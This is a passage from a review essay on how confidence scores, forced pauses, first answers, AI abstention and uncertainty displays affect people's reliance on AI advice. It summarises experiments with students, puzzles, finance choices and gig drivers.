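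That assumption requires a confidence score that separates the AI's strong predictions from its weak ones. If the AI is overconfident, people give the least attention to its confident mistakes, so the researchers advise against cutting $t_H$ to zero. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* found that a model's own estimate of its uncertainty can do more harm than good as a signal to the person working with it.

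### Testing the time rule

Rastogi and colleagues tried the rule on 479 people. They trained the AI on only seven of the ten facts, so only the participants knew how long each student studied, how often the student went out and whether the student received extra support. Each participant judged 40 students. The AI was at least 75% confident in its predictions for half of them, and it predicted correctly for about 70% of that half and 50% of the rest.

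| Group | Seconds per student | Right overall | Right when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time set by confidence | 10 if high, 25 if low | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time set by confidence, with a "high" or "low" label | 10 if high, 25 if low | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time by itself hardly helped. People who had 25 seconds for each low-confidence prediction, but didn't know why they had longer, corrected about as many of the AI's errors on those predictions as people who had 17.5 seconds. People who had 25 seconds and also saw the low-confidence label corrected significantly more, but still did much worse than people who had never seen the AI's prediction.

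No group was clearly more accurate overall than people working alone. Only ten of the 40 cases were low-confidence errors, so correcting another 6% of them raises overall accuracy by less than two percentage points.

The rule also unexpectedly made people less likely to agree with high-confidence predictions. Without the label, people whose time depended on confidence agreed with 84% of these predictions, compared with about 88% in the equal-time and random-time groups. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that people underrated the AI because they spent extra time only on its doubtful predictions. The label reduced this effect, presumably because it gave people a reason for the different time limits.

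No group saw the label without the changes in time, so we can't conclude that people need both the information and the time. The label may have produced the whole improvement, and it could have done so through a simple rule, such as "keep my own answer when the label is low".

### Why extra time needs extra knowledge

A person who thinks for longer may reject more wrong predictions, but also more right ones. For questions with two possible answers, let $c$ be the AI's accuracy on a set of cases. Suppose extra time raises the share of wrong predictions that people reject by $d_W$ and the share of right ones by $d_R$. Accuracy then changes by

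$$(1-c)\,d_W - c\,d_R.$$

Someone who knows nothing that the AI doesn't know can't tell its right predictions from its wrong ones, so when extra thought makes them reject more predictions, the share they reject rises by the same amount, $d$, for both kinds. Their accuracy then changes by $(1-2c)\,d$, where $c$ is the share of predictions the AI gets right. This change is negative whenever the AI is right more than half the time. If the AI is right 60% of the time and the person rejects ten more of every hundred right predictions and ten more of every hundred wrong ones, their accuracy drops by two percentage points.

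Suppose a person knows how many hours each student studies and the AI doesn't. With more time to use this fact, they might reject 20 percentage points more of the wrong predictions and five more of the right ones. Where the AI is right 60% of the time, they gain $0.4 \times 20 - 0.6 \times 5 = 5$ points. Where it is right 90% of the time, the same changes lose them $0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 20 = 2.5$ points. This is why the time rule favours doubtful cases, and why it can be reasonable to assume that extra time on confident ones won't help.

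The knowledge doesn't have to be a private fact. In the meal experiment, people could see the rice that the AI had missed. In the first student experiment, the planted errors reversed correct predictions, so anyone who had learned the usual patterns could notice that a prediction looked wrong. The AI's genuine errors concerned students who didn't fit those patterns, and those students probably misled people too. On the cost-benefit account of effort, checking for such errors had little expected benefit because it was unlikely to fix them, however long it took.

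The second student experiment shows the same difference. People working without the AI correctly judged 61.8% of the students the AI got wrong with low confidence, but only 29.8% of those it got wrong with high confidence. On a pass-or-fail question, 29.8% is worse than guessing, so the same facts must often have misled both people and the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) similarly concludes from earlier research that a person and an AI are more likely to do better together than either does alone when the person outperforms the AI.

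### Telling people what they do well

People may not know which cases they handle better than the AI. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) addressed this in *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* by supplementing an uncertainty display with guidance on what the AI and people are each capable of. They compared randomly assigned groups and had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

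Uncertainty displays alone did not improve people's decisions or their understanding of the AI, compared with seeing only its recommendations. When people also had the guidance, they were significantly better at relying on their own judgment when they should, and their overall performance improved "to some extent".

This fits the argument about knowledge, since a low score gives people a reason to doubt the AI but no way to know whether their own judgement is any better. However, the guidance may simply have given people a better heuristic, such as "keep my own answer on the types of case that people are good at".

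Schäfer and colleagues' exploratory analyses suggest that performance depended on the task's uncertainty and the case's type and difficulty, not on participants' numeracy (skill with numbers), need for cognition or familiarity with the format. This seems to conflict with Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion, but guidance may demand less effort than a forced pause, so people who dislike mental effort would have less reason to resist it.

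### Answering before asking the AI

A forced first answer can be a nuisance, so Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) made it optional in *Thinking Twice*. They called this a nudge, a change that steers people but is easy to avoid. Their 130 participants tried two puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The other was the Monty Hall problem, about whether to switch doors in a game show.

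One group worked without help and was right 33% of the time. A second group could click on three ready-made ChatGPT prompts for help straight away and was right 49% of the time. A third group could answer alone first, and nearly everyone did, before seeing the same puzzle again with the prompts. This group was right 38% of the time at first and 67% at the end.

ChatGPT's replies were always correct, so the experiment can't show whether answering first protects people from bad advice. The nudge seems to have worked largely by getting people to use the AI more. People who answered first opened an average of 1.33 prompts, compared with 0.63 in the group with immediate help. If the replies had been wrong, the extra prompts might have lowered accuracy.

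Hussein Keke and colleagues think people noticed a conflict between their own answer and ChatGPT's, which made them reason analytically. But people couldn't notice that conflict until they had opened a prompt, so it doesn't explain why more of them opened the first one. Committing to an answer may have made them aware of their doubts. They may also have assumed they were supposed to use ChatGPT, since the second screen offered little else that was new. A group that answered twice without AI would have shown how much people gain from answering a second time alone.

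HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people relied on a diagnostic AI more when they saw its explanation before forming their own assessment.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students visual puzzles to solve in three stages. In each puzzle, the panels follow a pattern and one is missing. The students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw its explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the parts of the picture that most affected its answer. They could change their answer at each stage and earned money for each correct answer.

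| Stage | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made students significantly more confident but no more accurate. When the AI was wrong, they were right on 34% of the puzzles both before and after reading the explanation, even though they had already judged for themselves and now had a third chance to look. Everyone went through the same stages, so the experiment can't show what difference answering on their own first made.

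When students in the study disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their initial answer, and 36% of the time if they had been most confident. Making people commit to an answer first could therefore help those who have good reason to be sure, but it could also make confident mistakes harder to correct.

Cohen and colleagues tested the effect of showing probabilities in separate experiments, without requiring people to answer first. On the visual puzzles, the AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw its probability for every option corrected 37.5% of its errors, more than any other group, but the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant. This group's accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 24.6% for people without an AI.

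Seeing the AI's probabilities didn't help people on a verbal logic test. They were right 47.0% of the time, about the same as people who saw only the AI's answer (48.5%). The AI often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so anyone who relied on the probabilities would have accepted many of those answers. People who read the AI's written explanations were right 72.5% of the time, which was better than the AI itself, although nothing forced them to pause. The explanations may have helped by giving them logical steps they could check.

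The researchers also used the answers they had already collected to calculate how accurate decisions on the visual puzzles would have been if the AI had decided whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the next one, and people who had seen the probabilities had decided the rest. Accuracy would have been 69.5%. This arrangement resembles the time rule with no time allowed for confident predictions, but nobody in the study worked under it.

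### Time, annoyance and rejected advice

Pauses add up quickly in routine work. Rastogi and colleagues mention companies whose software checks tens of thousands of invoices a day for fraud. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 flagged invoices would add more than eight hours. Limiting the wait to the 100 least certain predictions would reduce the total to 50 minutes.

Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Participants also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but these differences were not significant. They didn't find the task more difficult, which is surprising if the designs made them think much harder. But people can spend a 30-second wait without thinking about the task.

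Participants who trusted and liked the AI less did better when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between a design that people accept and one that works. But people may also have liked the AI less because they caught its mistakes. People high in need for cognition liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the simple ones, while people low in it showed no such difference.

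When the AI is usually right, the most serious drawback of these interventions is that people may reject good advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites a finding by He and colleagues (2025) that taking people through several visible steps could reduce overreliance but also lead to underreliance. In the meal experiment, the loss on right suggestions cancelled out most of the gain on wrong ones. A pause is easier to justify when accepting a wrong prediction does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as when a doctor might miss a cancer.

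Buçinca and colleagues suggest making people pause only when it is likely to improve their decision, and using the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition to predict when that is. This would save time and annoy people less, but a system that paused only on doubtful predictions would show confident mistakes without delay. In Cao and colleagues' skin experiment, for example, the AI called a cancer benign with 94% confidence.

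## Comparisons between people, tasks and workplaces

A pause or a confidence score may help one person and do nothing for another. In the earlier cost-benefit example, someone who would correct 80% of errors would expect to gain 16 cents by checking an answer marked 60%, more than the 5 cents needed to make checking worthwhile. Someone who would correct only 10% of errors would expect to gain 2 cents, so skipping the check would make sense.

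### Being able to check and wanting to check

Skill in a task mainly makes people more likely to correct an error when they check, while enjoying mental effort makes checking less of a burden. People can have either without the other. A tired doctor may be able to spot an error but not look for it. A keen amateur may miss the same error after looking for ten minutes. Guidance or training might help the amateur, while a forced pause or a reward is more likely to help the doctor.

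Researchers usually measure willingness to think as need for cognition, and findings on its effects are mixed. Buçinca and colleagues thought their forced pauses mainly helped people who enjoy thinking, but Schäfer and colleagues found no sign that the trait mattered when people saw uncertainty displays and guidance.

Numeracy affects how well people understand a confidence score. Someone who struggles with percentages may treat 60% and 90% alike, even if they know the case well. *Shades of Uncertainty* (Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people's responses to uncertainty displays varied with their numeracy, experience and way of making decisions. Schäfer and colleagues found no such link with numeracy in their exploratory analyses. Differences in display format may explain some of the disagreement, since reading a coloured light requires no arithmetic.

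Knowledge of machine learning could also help, since a person who knows that neural networks can be overconfident might distrust a confidence score of 95% on an unusual case. There is little evidence on this, and Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2024), in *Navigating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in AI-Driven Decisions*, call it a gap in the research. They aim to compare how people with different levels of machine-learning expertise handle epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

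Reyes and colleagues studied expertise in the task itself by testing two displays on 37 general participants and, separately, on ten experts in neuroimaging and neurology. Both displays showed an AI's forecast of how a patient's condition would change over two years, with green for normal cognition, blue for mild impairment and red for Alzheimer's disease. One display labelled the forecast's uncertainty as high or low, and the other used colour saturation to show degrees of uncertainty. The graded display made the AI seem more reliable and helped people recognise its limits, while the high-or-low display made them more confident in the moment. The researchers concluded that this trade-off depends on expertise, but ten experts are too few to show how much. Ratings of reliability and confidence also don't show whether anyone looked at the patient's data more carefully.

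### When the AI declines to advise

A system can also withhold a doubtful prediction. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people react to an AI that sometimes abstains from giving advice. Their 455 online participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or an investment. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

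One group received advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw only "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. On each of the last two decisions, the AI recommended to every participant a good option they had not chosen.

| | Advice every time | Advice withheld twice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who took the final advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
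| Other people who took the final advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden for self-rated experts (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden for other people (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The "experts" were the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, not professionals. The effect of abstention on acceptance of advice was significantly more positive for them than for the other participants. The five-point drop among the others could easily be due to chance.

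Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from disregarding the advice over time. Early on, those who had chosen a poor option took the AI's advice about 60% of the time, both in the group with abstentions and in the group with constant advice. Later, they took it 67% of the time with abstentions and 41% with constant advice. The decline under constant advice was not statistically significant ($p = 0.08$), but it is striking for a session of about 15 minutes, especially since the advice was always sound.

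Wolczynski and colleagues think these people tired of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with their own judgement. The burden ratings support this only weakly. In the researchers' mediation analysis, lower burden accounts for about 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose. The analysis found almost no other effect of abstention, but it assumed that any such effect was the same for experts and non-experts. If abstention made experts more receptive and non-experts less so, the two effects could cancel out in that estimate.

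The type of advice may also have mattered. On two of the middle decisions, people with constant advice received a recommendation for the other good option even if they had already chosen a good one, so they may have tired of pointless suggestions rather than of advice in general. The researchers found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance among these experts, but the group was small.

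Participants' opinion of their own skill predicted how they reacted to abstention, but their accuracy on their first choices did not. People may therefore act on how skilled they believe they are, though actual skill could still matter, because a few multiple-choice decisions measure it only roughly.

It's unclear whether abstention made anyone think harder. The researchers withheld advice at random, so a missing recommendation didn't indicate that a decision was difficult. The self-rated experts' final choices became more accurate relative to other people's, but the AI always recommended a good option, so resisting it less would have been enough to improve their accuracy. An experiment that included some bad advice could show whether abstention makes them more discerning.

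### Feeling sure about hard cases

In De Neys's model, people deliberate when they feel uncertain, which helps only if they feel uncertain about the cases they are likely to get wrong. *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) found that people often feel sure about such cases. In the study, 659 people identified a handwritten digit and 665 judged whether an online review was good, average or bad. Each judged one case with an AI prediction, and most also saw an explanation.

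The researchers varied people's uncertainty and the AI's uncertainty separately. They used a preliminary study to find cases that people often got wrong, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. They estimated the AI's uncertainty from repeated runs of its network, as Lester and colleagues did in the pharmacy experiment. They never showed people this estimate, but asked those who had seen an explanation to judge how confident the AI was.

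| | Digits | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Very confident in their own answer on easy cases | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| Very confident in their own answer on hard cases | 65.5% | 86.0% |
| Thought the AI was very confident when its uncertainty was low | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| Thought the AI was very confident when its uncertainty was high | 77.8% | 78.3% |

People were almost as confident about hard reviews as about easy ones. Among those who felt very confident on hard cases, 43% were wrong about the digit and 74% were wrong about the review. Errors were expected because the researchers chose cases that people tend to misjudge, but the high confidence was surprising. A person who feels this sure has little reason to examine the case, unless something on the screen makes them doubt their answer.

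People also rarely noticed when the AI was uncertain, even though those who saw explanations took at least twice as long as those who didn't, partly because they answered extra questions. For reviews, all three kinds of explanation raised the odds that people agreed with the AI's uncertain predictions, by a factor of between 2.7 and 5. Each kind of explanation came with its own small set of cases, so the cases may explain some of the differences. But the results suggest people can't work out the AI's uncertainty from an explanation, which is a good reason to display it, though Cau and colleagues did not test whether a display would have helped.

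### Present facts and future events

Checking reduces uncertainty less when an AI predicts the future, because some of the relevant facts don't exist yet. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024) compared planning for the present and the future by having 258 people choose the quickest and cheapest route for a trip. Some planned an immediate trip and saw exact figures for things like traffic. Others planned a trip two weeks ahead and saw ranges, estimates and probabilities, such as a low chance of rain. Participants had four, eight or twelve facts to consider, and they chose a route, saw the AI's suggestion and chose again. The AI was right on two of every three trips.

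*Living in the Age of AI* (Salimzadeh, 2024) reports that people chose the right route 72% of the time for present trips and 60% for future ones. They switched to the AI's suggestion more often on future trips (31% against 22%). When their first choice was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected it 38% of the time on future trips and 27% on present ones. Always following the AI would have given them the right route 67% of the time, so people did better than the AI on present trips but worse on future ones, even though they relied on it more for future trips.

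People handled disagreements with the AI worse on future trips than on present ones when the trips had fewer than twelve facts, but better when they had twelve. The researchers suggest that the task became so demanding that people gave up some control and followed the AI. If so, their decisions improved because they analysed the trip less.

The ranges and probabilities described the trip, not the AI's confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how people would use a confidence score for future events. The future trips differed from the present ones in timing and in the form of the information, so people might have handled a present trip just as badly if its traffic figures had been ranges.

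Another experiment from 2024 varied how predictable future events were without displaying the uncertainty. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues had 609 people run an imaginary bread shop. Most could use an AI's advice for 30 rounds. Daily demand ranged from 450 to 550 loaves for some and from 50 to 950 for others. People followed the AI in 37.5% of rounds when demand was steady and 48.3% when it was erratic, even though their average trust in it was lower with erratic demand (3.8 out of 7, compared with 4.8). When demand was erratic, people may have trusted their own orders even less than the AI's.

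Altintas and colleagues point out that Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) found the opposite, that people resisted algorithms more when outcomes were less predictable. Altintas and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2021) in which uncertainty information made people take longer but did not affect their trust or the quality of their decisions.

*Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (2024) reports an experiment on forecasting college admissions that varied the difficulty of the task and the uncertainty display. People's reliance on the model depended on the difficulty and on how uncertain the model was. Displays that ranked uncertainty in ordered levels were more likely to help people adjust their reliance appropriately. People could have made this adjustment with a simple rule, without examining the applicants.

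### Time pressure and stakes

Few experiments vary time pressure or stakes while showing people the AI's uncertainty. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, everyone who saw a "low" confidence label also had the longer time limit. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the reward but didn't display the AI's uncertainty.

The cost-benefit formula gives an idea of what such experiments might find. If checking costs 5 cents' worth of effort and corrects 80% of errors, it pays for a prediction marked 60% once a right answer is worth about 16 cents:

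$$\frac{5}{0.4 \times 0.8} \approx 16.$$

People would check a prediction marked 95% only if a right answer were worth more than $1.25. For the doubtful prediction, the threshold would be 16 cents. The score would make a difference only between those amounts, where people would check the doubtful prediction and accept the confident one. Time pressure raises the cost of checking. If it doubled that cost, the thresholds would double to about 31 cents and $2.50.

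On this account, a display that works well in an experiment with small bonuses could make little difference in a hospital, where doctors may check every serious diagnosis anyway. It could also fail in a hospital where doctors are too busy to check. People won't follow the formula exactly, but an experiment could test whether a score affects checking most when the stakes are moderate.

### A week with gig drivers

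Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and had little effect on participants' lives. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, studied 51 drivers who worked through apps such as Uber and DoorDash in four American cities. A tool estimated their earnings for each hour of the week and recommended when to work. The drivers used it for seven days over up to two weeks and were free to ignore its schedules.

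The researchers compared four displays:

- a single average figure for each hour and for the whole week
- average figures for each hour and each day
- ranges for each hour and the week, with a pessimistic, an average and an optimistic figure
- the same ranges with more cautious wording, which described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn

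The pessimistic and optimistic figures came from the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. Drivers rated their trust before using the tool, at the end of each day and after the last day. Chen and colleagues counted a driver as relying on the tool if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and completed the next day's survey.

| Display | Trust before use | Daily trust | Trust at the end | Continued reliance |
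|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weekly figure | 3.34 | 3.16 | 3.59 | 32% |
| Daily figures | 3.63 | 3.08 | 3.27 | 60% |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 50% |
| Ranges with cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 3.21 | 59% |

Trust is on a scale from 1 to 5. The figures for daily trust, final trust and reliance are statistical estimates for drivers who felt they had earned less than the tool predicted. The final survey used different questions, so comparing displays within a column is safer than comparing one display's figures across columns.

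Before using the tool, drivers trusted it 0.85 points more when it gave ranges than when it gave a single weekly figure. The difference shrank to 0.36 points in the daily ratings and disappeared by the end. Only the initial difference was statistically significant. The ranges may have seemed informative at first but mattered less once drivers could compare the estimates with their earnings.

Drivers trusted the tool more, and were more likely to keep using it, on days when they thought they had earned at least as much as it predicted. In interviews, three of seven drivers said that their first day or two affected how willing they were to follow its schedules for the rest of the study.

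Drivers who saw daily figures or cautiously worded ranges relied on the tool significantly more than those who saw a single weekly figure, but they didn't trust it more. Missed surveys may explain some of the difference in reliance, because they counted as not relying on the tool and only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days. Drivers who lost trust may also have left before reporting it. With about a dozen drivers per display and many comparisons, these differences are suggestive at best.

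Three of the four interviewed drivers who were shown ranges paid more attention to the optimistic figure than to the average. Some drivers also used the tool's estimates as targets. Aiming for the highest number is a simple rule that ignores how likely that number is, so these drivers may have used the range without thinking much about uncertainty.

Two drivers thought the pessimistic figures were too low, and one of them lost trust in the tool partly because of this. They may have been right about their own earnings, since the ranges came from many drivers' records and a skilled driver might never have a day as bad as the pessimistic figure. A range can be accurate for drivers as a group and still be too wide for one driver.

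Field evidence from medicine is more informative about AI advice in general than about uncertainty displays. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Lebovitz and colleagues of radiologists in three hospital departments. In two of them, the radiologists stopped using the AI's results because they found it too demanding to reconcile them with their own judgement. Reyes and colleagues cite a study of hospital bed demand forecasts in which prominent uncertainty displays made people less willing to follow the AI. Neither finding shows whether a display led people to examine a case.

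### What repeated use could do

With practice, people could learn when a confidence score is worth acting on. This takes many cases, even if they always find out whether the AI was right. The typical sampling error in an observed success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the true success rate and $n$ the number of predictions. For 25 predictions marked 80%, this is 8 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated AI could easily be right on anything from 64% to 96% of them. After 100 predictions, the likely range narrows to between 72% and 88%. If only one prediction in ten has that score, a person needs about 1,000 cases to see 100 of them.

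A week is too short for a driver to learn much about the reliability of a predicted range of daily earnings. Suppose a calibrated range contains a driver's earnings on 80% of days, and each day is independent. The chance that it does so on all seven days is $0.8^7$, or about 21%. About four drivers in five would therefore see it fail at least once, and some might wrongly conclude that it was unreliable. Doctors who use forecasts of Alzheimer's disease have a harder problem, because they may wait years to learn whether a forecast was right.

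Repeated use could also make people stop noticing the display. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on medical software showing that clinicians who received large numbers of alerts accepted fewer of them. Even well-calibrated confidence scores could have a similar problem. Most predictions marked 60% are right, so a person who checks them will usually find nothing wrong and may stop checking.

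Researchers have measured the effects of repeated use mostly on trust and acceptance. Chen and colleagues followed trust and continued use for a week. Wolczynski and colleagues found that self-rated experts accepted less advice over eight decisions, and asked about mental burden once, at the end. Altintas and colleagues recorded how often people followed the AI over 30 rounds. None of them reports whether people examined cases more or less carefully as they got used to an uncertainty display.

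To find out, researchers could record how often people open the evidence behind doubtful and confident predictions over several weeks. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| | Doubtful predictions checked | Confident predictions checked |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 50% | 30% |
| Later, if people learn to use the display | 60% | 10% |
| Later, if people stop noticing the display | 15% | 10% |

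Learning and fatigue both reduce the total amount of checking, so that total can't be used to tell them apart. The display would also have to be well calibrated, because people who learn that a score is uninformative have good reason to ignore it.
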